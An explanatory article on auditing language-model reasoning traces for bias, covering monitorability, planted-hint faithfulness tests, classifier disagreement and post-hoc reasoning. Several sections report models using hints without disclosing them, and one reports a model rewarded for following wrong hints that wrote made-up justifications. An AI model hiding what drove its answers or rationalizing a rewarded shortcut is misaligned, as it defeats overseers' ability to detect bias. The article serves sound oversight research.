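# Auditing AI reasoning traces for biases and blind spots

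## Reasoning traces, metacognition and what an audit looks for

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Most of it is ordinary prose in which the model restates the question, tries and drops an approach, or does a calculation and checks it. An auditor reads the trace or runs related tests to find reasons why a user should be less confident in the answer. For example, an irrelevant detail may have changed the answer, or the conclusion may depend on a step that the trace omits.

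Audits of this kind require few resources and no access to the model's internals. They do, however, depend on the reasoning trace being related to how the model reached its answer. It is partly related, because of how a model produces text.

### How a model writes its trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, the software appends it, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. If x is the user's prompt and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens that follow, the probability of a whole response is

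p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The trace comes before the answer in this sequence, so every token of the answer depends on a context that includes the entire trace. The same formula applies to both, and a marker in the text shows where the trace ends and the answer begins.

*Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, then divides 147 by 21 and gets no remainder, so the answer is 21. The 147 that the model writes down is both output and working memory, because the next division uses it.

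How much a model needs this memory depends on its architecture. Nearly all frontier systems are Transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a result from a late layer can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token. In a model with 80 layers, a single token gets 80 layers of serial computation, whereas a trace of 1,000 tokens allows up to 80,000. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace at some point.

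A reasoning trace carries little information per token, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. The model's layers also pass long lists of numbers from token to token, which don't appear in the text. The trace is therefore just part of the model's working memory, and Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning on hard tasks must appear in it. They add that people can by default understand what appears, because models learn from human text and tend to keep using words as people do.

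They also distinguish two reasons why a trace might be informative. On a hard enough task, the model has to write out its reasoning to succeed. On easier tasks, it may tend to do so anyway, but nothing guarantees it. This difference matters for bias because rejecting a job application over the applicant's name doesn't take a long chain of steps. It could happen within a single pass through the layers, and an auditor would then have only that tendency to rely on.

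In reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for good results, they often score only the final output. The reward then shapes the trace indirectly, by reinforcing whatever helps the model reach the right answer. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it spares the trace some of the pressure to look helpful and harmless that applies to what users see. But developers also haven't rewarded the trace for accurately describing how the model reached its answer, and experiments have repeatedly found traces that omit an influence on the answer.

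### What an outside auditor gets to read

A researcher who runs a model on her own machines can read the whole trace, but a customer of the large providers usually cannot. No setting in Anthropic's interface returns the raw text. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer Claude models only if they request it. According to its guide *Reasoning models*, OpenAI provides a summary on request and withholds the raw tokens. OpenAI also keeps reasoning unreadable when a developer carries it over from one call to the next. Google provides summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts to developers who turn the option on. The main exceptions are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* is a guide for people who host the company's own open-weight models and so have the raw trace.

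There is a safety argument for withholding reasoning traces from the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, declines to recommend publication because developers who knew that the public would read the traces might train them to look presentable. Korbak and colleagues raise the same worry but make no recommendation. When traces are withheld, outside auditors often have to work from a paraphrase or summary.

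It is hard to say how much accuracy an auditor loses by reading a retelling instead of the original trace. The closest evidence comes from *Audit Without Verification* (2026), which gave an LLM auditor either the raw documentation of an episode or a report on it by a chain of language models. The auditor scored 60.3% on the documentation and 4.1% on the reports. Each report included the chain's conclusion as well as its observations, and the auditor tended to adopt that conclusion. Deleting the clause that stated it raised the score to 45.2%. The drop varied between auditors, was small when the chain consisted of Claude models, and disappeared in a second domain where the record held enough independent evidence. A provider's summary of a trace is a different kind of document, so these figures do not transfer. The same problem might still arise, since a summary is also likely to keep the conclusion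 and lose some of the detail a reader would need to dispute it.

### Metacognition

Researchers who want a model to notice its own mistakes often borrow the term "metacognition" from psychology, where it means, roughly, thinking about one's own thinking. John Flavell mapped out the subject in his 1979 paper *Metacognition and cognitive monitoring*. He described metacognitive knowledge, which is a person's stored beliefs about tasks, strategies, and themselves and others as thinkers, and metacognitive experiences, such as the feeling halfway through a chapter that one hasn't absorbed any of it.

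Psychologists still use the model of metacognition from Nelson and Narens (1990), which splits cognition into an object-level, which does the remembering or calculating, and a meta-level, which keeps track of how that work is going. In monitoring, the meta-level receives information from the object-level, and in control it sends instructions back. Koriat (2000) defines monitoring as a person's subjective assessment of their own knowledge, and control as the processes that presumably use that assessment. A student monitors when she judges that she has mastered chapter three, and she exercises control when she moves on to chapter four. She can do one without the other, for instance by realising that she has not understood the chapter and moving on anyway. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents the scheme as a feedback loop, in which a system compares its present state with a target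 state, acts on the difference and compares again.

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no clear definition of "metacognition" as applied to language models. Researchers often use the word for simply reflecting on an output and then revising it, which the survey describes as only loosely aligned with the psychological idea. Others use it for a model's ability to judge its competence from its internal representations, or for a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

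The analogy calls for caution because the same network writes both a reasoning step and any remark about that step, one token at a time and by the same calculation. The words "wait, that can't be right" look like monitoring, and a change of method in the next line looks like control. But the remark might reflect an assessment of the step, or it might just be what tends to come next in text of this kind. Researchers still disagree about whether models have privileged access to their own states, meaning information about themselves that nobody could recover from the input alone. An auditor can leave that question open and check only whether the trace contains a remark about a problem and whether anything changed afterwards.

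### Who reviews, and for what

In self-review, the model that wrote the trace checks it, either in the same conversation or when someone hands the text back to it. This takes little effort, but the model may still have the blind spot that produced the error. An external reviewer can read the trace instead. This is usually another model call in a fresh context, not committed to the earlier reasoning. A model that reviews traces to assign a label or score is usually called an LLM judge.

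An experimenter can change one thing in the input, run the model again and compare the decisions without reading the trace. This can expose an influence that doesn't show in the trace. But it reveals little about how the influence worked, and it covers only the attributes she thought to vary.

What these reviewers look for falls under three headings, and a short invented trace can show all of them. A company asks a model to screen applications for a warehouse supervisor, a job that requires five years' experience. The trace runs:

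> (1) The applicant has supervised a team since 2019 and it is now 2025, so six years. That meets the requirement.
> (2) Wait, let me double-check. 2025 minus 2019 is 6. Yes.
> (3) She took nine months out in 2018 to look after a child. That could suggest weaker commitment.
> (4) Let me verify the experience again. 2019 to 2025, six years. Correct.
> (5) The role includes night shifts, so reliability matters. Reject.

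Line 3 points to a possible bias, which here means a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by some attribute of the input. Favouring applicants with more experience is also a bias in this sense, and whether a given shift is unfair is a separate question. One trace cannot establish a bias, because the shift has to be systematic. To test for one, the experimenter would submit many applications in two versions, identical except for the nine months of childcare, and count the discordant pairs, in which the two versions receive opposite decisions. If the version with the break gets the less favourable decision in most of these pairs, the result supports the suspicion.

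In this trace the model at least cites the break as a reason, which researchers call verbalization. If the applicant's surname had also counted against her, nothing in the five lines would show it. The same hidden effect across many applications would be an unverbalized bias.

In lines 2 and 4, the model checks the same easy subtraction and gets it right both times, but it never examines the doubtful inference in line 3. One instance means little, but if the same habit appeared across hundreds of traces, it would suggest that phrases like "let me double-check" are poor evidence that the model has checked anything important.

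The last thing an audit looks for is a gap, which is a step, assumption or alternative that the conclusion needs and the trace leaves out. Going from line 3 to line 5 assumes that a break for childcare seven years ago predicts unreliability on night shifts now. The trace doesn't include this assumption or any defence of it. It also leaves out the obvious alternative of asking for a reference. Gaps are awkward for reviewers because they can't point to a faulty sentence and have to work out what is missing.

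### Plausible, correct, faithful, monitorable

Four different kinds of praise for a trace are easy to run together. Each can hold while the other three fail.

| Property | Meaning | A case where it holds alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A reader finds the reasoning convincing | A smooth refusal of a loan rests on a miscalculated debt ratio, while the applicant's postcode, which the trace never mentions, decided the matter |
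| Correct | The steps are true and follow from one another | A valid proof, so eccentric that readers doubt it, follows an answer that the model had simply recalled, with no sign of the recall |
| Faithful | The trace reflects what actually produced the answer | The model really did work in the garbled shorthand on the page, with a slip in the arithmetic, and nobody can decode it |
| Monitorable | A reader can detect a given property of the model's behaviour | The text is nonsense that played no part in the answer, but it always runs to double length when the model has copied the user's opinion |

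Faithfulness and monitorability are the two terms most often confused. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects the model's computation. Monitorability is also a matter of degree, but it depends on who is reading the trace and what they want to find out, so the same trace can be useful for detecting copied answers and useless for detecting bias. Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can be worth monitoring even if it doesn't represent the whole process.

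A trace can reach the right answer through a faulty step, so a correct answer does not show that the reasoning is sound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM monitors, with and without a trusted reference answer, on traces that included such cases. When the final answer was wrong, having the reference answer raised the share of errors the monitors caught by 0.299. When the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, there was no evidence of improvement (a change of −0.083, 95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030).

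### The measures

If we know which traces contain a flaw, we can measure how well a reviewer flags them. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of flawed traces that the reviewer flags. The false-positive rate is the share of sound traces that the reviewer flags. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are flawed.

Precision depends heavily on how common the flaw is. If 50 of 1,000 traces are flawed, a reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 40 flawed traces and 95 sound ones, so precision is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If 500 are flawed, the same reviewer flags 400 flawed traces and 50 sound ones, and precision rises to 89%. A tool can therefore show much higher precision on a test set in which half the traces are flawed than it will in daily use.

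Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound traces that the reviewer does not flag. This average can rise while a specific weakness remains. In the experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, giving monitors the reference answer raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but the monitors got no better at spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer.

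Many reviewers give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a trace is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed trace scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. If three flawed traces score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the flawed trace scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. AUROC does not depend on how common the flaw is, so it cannot be used on its own to estimate precision.

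Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, human or machine, after an allowance for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two people label 100 traces and each flags ten, but only five traces are flagged by both. They also agree on the 85 traces that neither flags, so pₒ is 0.90. pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less reassuring than 90% agreement.

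## Whether the trace mentions what moved the answer

A trace can be well argued and still leave out whatever decided the answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know what moved the answer, and the simplest way to get them is to introduce the influence themselves.

### The planted-hint test

An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say B. She then asks it again with a cue towards a different option, for example a line reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model stays with B, or moves to A or D, she sets the case aside. If it moves to C, she keeps the case and checks whether the second trace cites the professor. The score over many questions is

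F = (switches to the hinted option where the trace cites the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Most papers call F the faithfulness rate, though it covers only one influence, which the experimenter chose. A trace could cite that influence and leave out others.

Some of the cases she keeps will be accidents. Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, and now and then the new answer will happen to be C. The trace then has no influence to report, but the case still counts against the model. The usual correction estimates the number of accidents from switches to options that nobody hinted at. Let n be the number of options, p the share of questions where the answer moves to the hinted option, and q the share where it moves to some other option. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted one, there are n − 2 other options. If accidental switches spread evenly,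 each option receives q / (n − 2) of them, including the hinted one. The share of kept cases that the hint really caused is then

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected score is F / α, capped at 1. Suppose that out of 1,000 four-option questions, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 60 move to one of the other two. About 30 of the 200 are probably accidents, so α is 0.85. If 68 of the 200 traces cite the hint, F is 34% and the corrected score is 40%.

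The correction works less well when the hint is correct. A model that first got a question wrong may get it right on the second try, and its new answer will then match the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, warns that Anthropic's attempt to correct for guessing may not work in all cases. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, avoids much of the problem by using only wrong hints, on questions that the model answers correctly without them. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by chance.

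The test also discards most of its data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases. Earlier work had counted these cases as faithful by default, but many of the traces never mentioned the cue. It isn't obvious that they should have, since a cue that didn't change the answer isn't a reason for it. The paper also scored verbosity, meaning whether a trace includes every factor needed to solve the task. Several strong models listed the factors for each question, Claude 4 Sonnet merged the lists, and a smaller model checked the trace against the merged list. Some models scored well on citing cues but still left out important factors, and a planted hint can't reveal those omissions.

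### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the position of the right answer followed a pattern across the worked examples. In others, an authority figure favoured one option. The models' answers shifted towards the biased option, and their explanations didn't mention the biasing features.

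Turpin and colleagues found that the answer changed with a feature of the prompt that none of the explanations mentioned. An online essay titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against a simple causal picture in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer, so that a feature of the prompt could affect the answer only through the trace. The feature could still have altered the reasoning without being named in it, and this possibility became important in the later dispute.

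In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six types of hint on questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a professor's opinion or a block of fake metadata containing the answer. Others suggested wrongdoing. For one of these, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

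According to Anthropic's summary, Claude's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where Claude had used one, and R1's did so in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

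Chen and colleagues thought reinforcement learning on demanding tasks might help, since a model that relies more on its trace is more likely to write down what it is using. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding correct results. The rate at which it cited hints rose quickly at first, by a relative 63% on one evaluation and 41% on the other. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, despite much more training.

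In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In its traces, it often made up a case for the wrong answer, and in one example it settled on the right answer and then abruptly switched. Developers sometimes reward a shortcut by accident, and this result suggests that reading traces might not reveal it.

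Both experiments used short quizzes with hints that were easy to understand, and Anthropic notes that the tasks were not hard enough to require a trace. The models date from early 2025, and several generations have followed. The low rates are good evidence that a reasoning model can leave out an influence, but poor estimates of how often current models do.

### Twelve open-weight models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers to see whether the rates held more widely. Each model answered 300 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of them were text, and in 10,276 runs with these hints, the answer switched to the suggested option. The sixth reordered the options so that the targeted wrong answer came first, which caused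 few switches and added no text for a classifier to detect.

Two classifiers then checked the same 10,276 traces. One was Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to decide whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other was a two-stage pipeline that first searched for set phrases, such as a statement that the professor believes something, and passed any trace that contained one. A panel of three language models then judged the rest by majority vote. Young did not correct for answers that switched by chance, though he set the models to their least random sampling.

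| Hint | What the prompt contained | Switches | Cited, according to Sonnet | Cited, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | A remark that the automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
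| Unethical | An answer from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The models differed widely in how often they cited the hint. Sonnet judged that ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so in 39.7% of switches and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models did better in the two families where Young could compare generations, with DeepSeek rising from 74.8% to 89.9% and Qwen from 56.3% to 68.3%. Young attributes the differences mainly to training, which is plausible, but the developers changed many things between these models and the experiment can't separate their effects.

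How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. In Sonnet's verdicts, they acknowledged the two social-pressure hints (a professor's opinion and the model's own supposed earlier answer) least often and the two rule-breaking hints (the grader and the stolen key) most often. Young had expected them to acknowledge subtle cues such as metadata least. He suggests, without testing either explanation, that safety training may encourage models to flag violations, while deferring to an expert conflicts with training to reason independently. A study he cites by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers had a broadly similar result. On 445 logic puzzles, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

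This ordering is awkward for auditors. Wrongdoing is conspicuous and a reader would look for it anyway, whereas a model that goes along with the user's opinion may write a trace with nothing odd in it. But the ordering depends heavily on the classifier. According to the pipeline, models cited the professor's opinion more often than any other hint, at 97.3%.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

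The two classifiers disagreed because they tested for different things. Suppose a trace mentions the professor's view, discusses the chemistry for two pages, and then settles on the professor's option on chemical grounds. A phrase search finds "the professor believes" and passes the trace, but a judge who asks whether the trace gives the professor's view as a reason for the answer may well fail it.

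*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) breaks the disagreement down by hint. On the professor hint, the pipeline passed 883 traces that Sonnet failed, while Sonnet passed only two that the pipeline failed. Agreement on this hint was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, compared with 0.42 on the grader hint. The phrase search alone gave an overall rate of 74.4%, lower than the full pipeline's because the panel of judges passed some traces that contained none of the phrases.

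The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moved from ninth to third. These shifts and a rank correlation of 0.67 suggest only moderate agreement between the two classifiers, although *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable.

Nobody labelled a sample of the traces by hand, so neither number can be treated as the true one. The question Sonnet answered is closer to what an auditor wants to know, because a trace can repeat a factor without giving it as a reason. But Sonnet's verdicts are harder to check than a phrase match, because deciding whether a trace "depends" on a hint takes judgement, and another judge might decide differently.

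This makes comparisons between studies unreliable. R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me* and 39% in Anthropic's study, though both nominally tested the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judges probably applied different standards. Such a rate means little without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

### What reaches the answer text

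These rates all concern the reasoning trace, but many users read only the answer. Young also searched both traces and answers for keywords such as "professor", "grader" and "unauthorized". Across the 12 models, keywords appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of answers. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with keywords in 93.0% of traces and 0.0% of answers.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorts 10,506 switches, now including the reordered options, by where the keywords appeared.

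| Keyword in the trace | Keyword in the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would therefore have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The share of cases with a keyword in the trace but not the answer also varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

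Young writes that models suppress what they have noticed, although he also proposes that the gap is a by-product of training and not deliberate deception. The prompt and the keyword search may explain part of the gap. The prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply that names an option has little room to describe what influenced it. Keyword searches are also more likely to find matches in long texts. The list for metadata hints included "source" and the list for grader hints included "evaluation", and either word could easily appear by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a difference between 93.0% and 0.0% is too large to be explained by chance matches.

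These figures support reading the trace where it is available. None of the three papers tested whether a provider's summary would keep a passing reference to the professor.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Planted hints are artificial, since few users tell a model that they have stolen the answer key. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them, as Young notes in his review of earlier work.

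One way to find an influence that the trace doesn't mention is to ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then ask again in a separate conversation with the rivers swapped. Unless the lengths are equal, exactly one answer should be yes. Models sometimes answer yes to both or no to both, and write a sensible-looking comparison each time.

A single contradiction could be a slip, for instance if the model recalled a length incorrectly in one of the conversations. But if the model leans the same way on many questions with the same wording, its answers probably come from a response to the wording, such as a tendency to say yes, rather than from the comparison in the trace. Neither trace mentions this influence, and an auditor who saw only one of them might find nothing wrong with it.

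Unlike planted hints, the method doesn't require the experimenter to know in advance what the influence is. But it shows only that the two justifications can't both be right, not what produced them, and it works only for questions whose answers constrain one another. Such contradictions are also uncommon, though even a low rate could matter when a system attempts a problem thousands of times and keeps the most convincing attempt, since that attempt might have a persuasive but unfaithful trace.

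### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

Findings like these have led some researchers to warn against treating traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges this practice, estimating that 244 out of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also regard it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the count was 17 out of 27.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that the planted-hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace holds only part of the model's working, so it might omit the hint and still be accurate about what it includes.

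Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual test on three small models that had not been trained for long reasoning, using questions from three datasets. When the hint changed a model's answer, the trace failed to cite the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested whether these traces affected the answer. When they replaced the trace with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also altered the model's parameters to remove individual reasoning steps. In one model, this showed that at least half of the traces they could test that didn't cite the hint contained a step that mattered to the answer. This is a low bar, because one such step was enough for the whole trace to count as faithful.

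Their next experiment sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would cite the hint. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those cited the hint, the estimate for one question is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, the curves hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor reflects compression, since the model can cite him if it gets more chances.

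This conclusion doesn't follow from the curves. The probability that a model cites the hint at least once can only go up with more attempts. A model that cites it at random in 10% of its responses will do so at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time, and one that cites it in 0.1% will do so less than 2% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random citation would produce similar growth for every type of hint, but the growth depends on the starting rate. An auditor also usually has only one trace for each decision, so she can't pick the best of 16.

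Their strongest evidence comes from mixing and matching inputs and traces. Let x be the question without the hint and c the trace it produced. Let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the trace that came from it. Using only traces that don't cite the hint, they measured the probability p_h that the model assigns to the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

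The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the original trace. The indirect effect is measured by keeping the original question and swapping in the trace that the hint produced. If the trace had no influence on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero. With the professor hint, it was above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. With the metadata hint, which reveals the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. The indirect effect was also clearly above zero in several settings with two larger models, though for one of them, the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, it was negative with the metadata hint.

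A hint can influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. For example, the prompt says that a professor favours C, and the model writes an argument for C. That argument then makes C more likely even if the professor's opinion is removed from the prompt. The trace helps produce the answer rather than justifying it afterwards, but it still misleads a reader who wants to know why the model argued for C and not B.

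Judging whether a trace cites the hint is hard to automate, and the study's LLM judge did it poorly. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it flagged as citing the hint actually did (its precision), and it found only 31% of the traces that did (its recall). When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that used dots and altered parameters, this time on traces containing none of the hint's words, their findings held.

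### When the model needs its trace

METR offers a different defence, arguing that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, just as it can do other easy tasks. Hints that take some working out should be harder to use this way.

To test this, METR's researchers wrote maths problems with whole-number answers, which a model can't easily guess, and kept only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. They then supplied one of 131 clues to the answer, ranging from a plain statement to a puzzle buried in an email exchange. For each clue, they measured how much probability the model gave to the clue's answer when it had to respond without a trace. All three of the clues they copied from Anthropic's earlier evaluation were trivial by this measure.

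They also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue in its trace. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step of working out the clue. Suppose the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2. If the model writes that it dreamt about multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7, its trace fails the strict standard but meets the relaxed one.

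Models were unreliable under the strict standard, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed standard, METR found three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the model needed a trace to use the clue, and those three may have been mislabeled. This result fits the architectural argument that a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used one and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clues were so simple that the solver never needed a trace, o3 caught 99% of the runs that used them, on average. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that automated monitoring is more reliable for more complex reasoning.

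There are two reasons not to carry these figures over to bias audits. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make models use them, and it acknowledges that this may also have made the models mention clues more often. Second, the detector had an unusually clear sign to look for, because a trace that reaches the correct answer to a very hard maths problem without a valid derivation is suspicious in itself. In a bias audit, a trace that rejects a job applicant can seem reasonable even if the applicant's name affected the decision.

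### Where the dispute leaves an auditor

Zaman and Srivastava show that a low score on the planted-hint test doesn't make the trace irrelevant to the answer, and METR's results suggest that models rarely leave out reasoning they need to write down. Anthropic's 25% on that test doesn't mean that three-quarters of a trace is made up.

The low scores hold despite both objections. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, and they don't claim that all traces are faithful. Someone looking for bias needs the trace to report that influence. If it leaves out the factor that decided an applicant's rejection, it matters little to the applicant whether the trace was unfaithful or incomplete.

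METR's reassurance is also weakest where bias is most likely, because a name or an accent, like the professor's hint, can affect the answer without step-by-step reasoning. An auditor can follow up if a trace cites such a factor as a reason, but if it doesn't, she still has to vary the factor and see whether the decision changes.

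## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A trace can mention everything that influenced an answer and still have no effect on it. Suppose a model immediately recalls that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then writes four accurate sentences about why the capital isn't Sydney. The sentences leave nothing out, but the model would have answered "Canberra" without them, so an auditor who found a flaw in one of them would have learned nothing about the answer.

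In post-hoc reasoning, or rationalization, a model writes out its reasoning after its conclusion is already settled. In other cases, the model uses the written steps to compute the answer, as when it finds a greatest common divisor and needs each remainder to calculate the next. Both kinds of reasoning can look equally careful. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to alter the text and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internals.

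### Damaging the trace

The standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predates reasoning models, and the model's traces averaged only four sentences.

In the truncation test, also called early answering, the experimenter cuts the trace after no sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on, and asks for an answer each time. She then plots how often the shortened trace leads to the same answer as the full one. Here are two curves with invented numbers, for traces of four sentences:

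| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, recall questions | 90% | 92% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Same answer, word problems | 30% | 35% | 50% | 85% | 100% |

On the recall questions, the model gives its final answer 90% of the time with no trace. On the word problems, the third sentence of the trace makes the largest difference. With the points joined by straight lines, the area between the curve and the 100% line is 0.05 for the recall questions and 0.41 for the word problems. A small area suggests that most of the reasoning is post-hoc.

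Lanham and colleagues found areas from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems. The area was a poor guide to whether the trace improved accuracy, so a trace can evidently change many answers without making them better. A set of logic questions from China's civil service exam had the second-largest area, 0.26, yet the trace raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point.

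In the second test, another language model rewrites one sentence to contain a mistake, and the model under test continues from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that 6% wasn't an option and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. A changed answer like this suggests the model wasn't ignoring its trace. This test ranked the eight tasks in almost the same order as truncation did.

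In one of the other two tests, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of dots to see whether a trace helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute over. Accuracy didn't rise with the number of dots. In the other, they paraphrased the traces to see whether the exact wording carries information that human readers miss. Paraphrasing should destroy such information, but accuracy stayed about the same. Both results come from a 2023 model that wasn't trained to reason at length, so they don't settle either question for current systems.

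Replacing a trace with dots, as Zaman and Srivastava did, can also show whether the answer needed it. But a model may follow a trace it doesn't need. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small chat models on four yes-or-no tasks. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, the trace added little to accuracy, yet every model switched its answer on more than half of the questions when the researchers altered the trace to imply the opposite answer. So even when truncation or dots show that a model could have managed without its reasoning, inserting mistakes is still necessary to test whether bad reasoning can mislead it.

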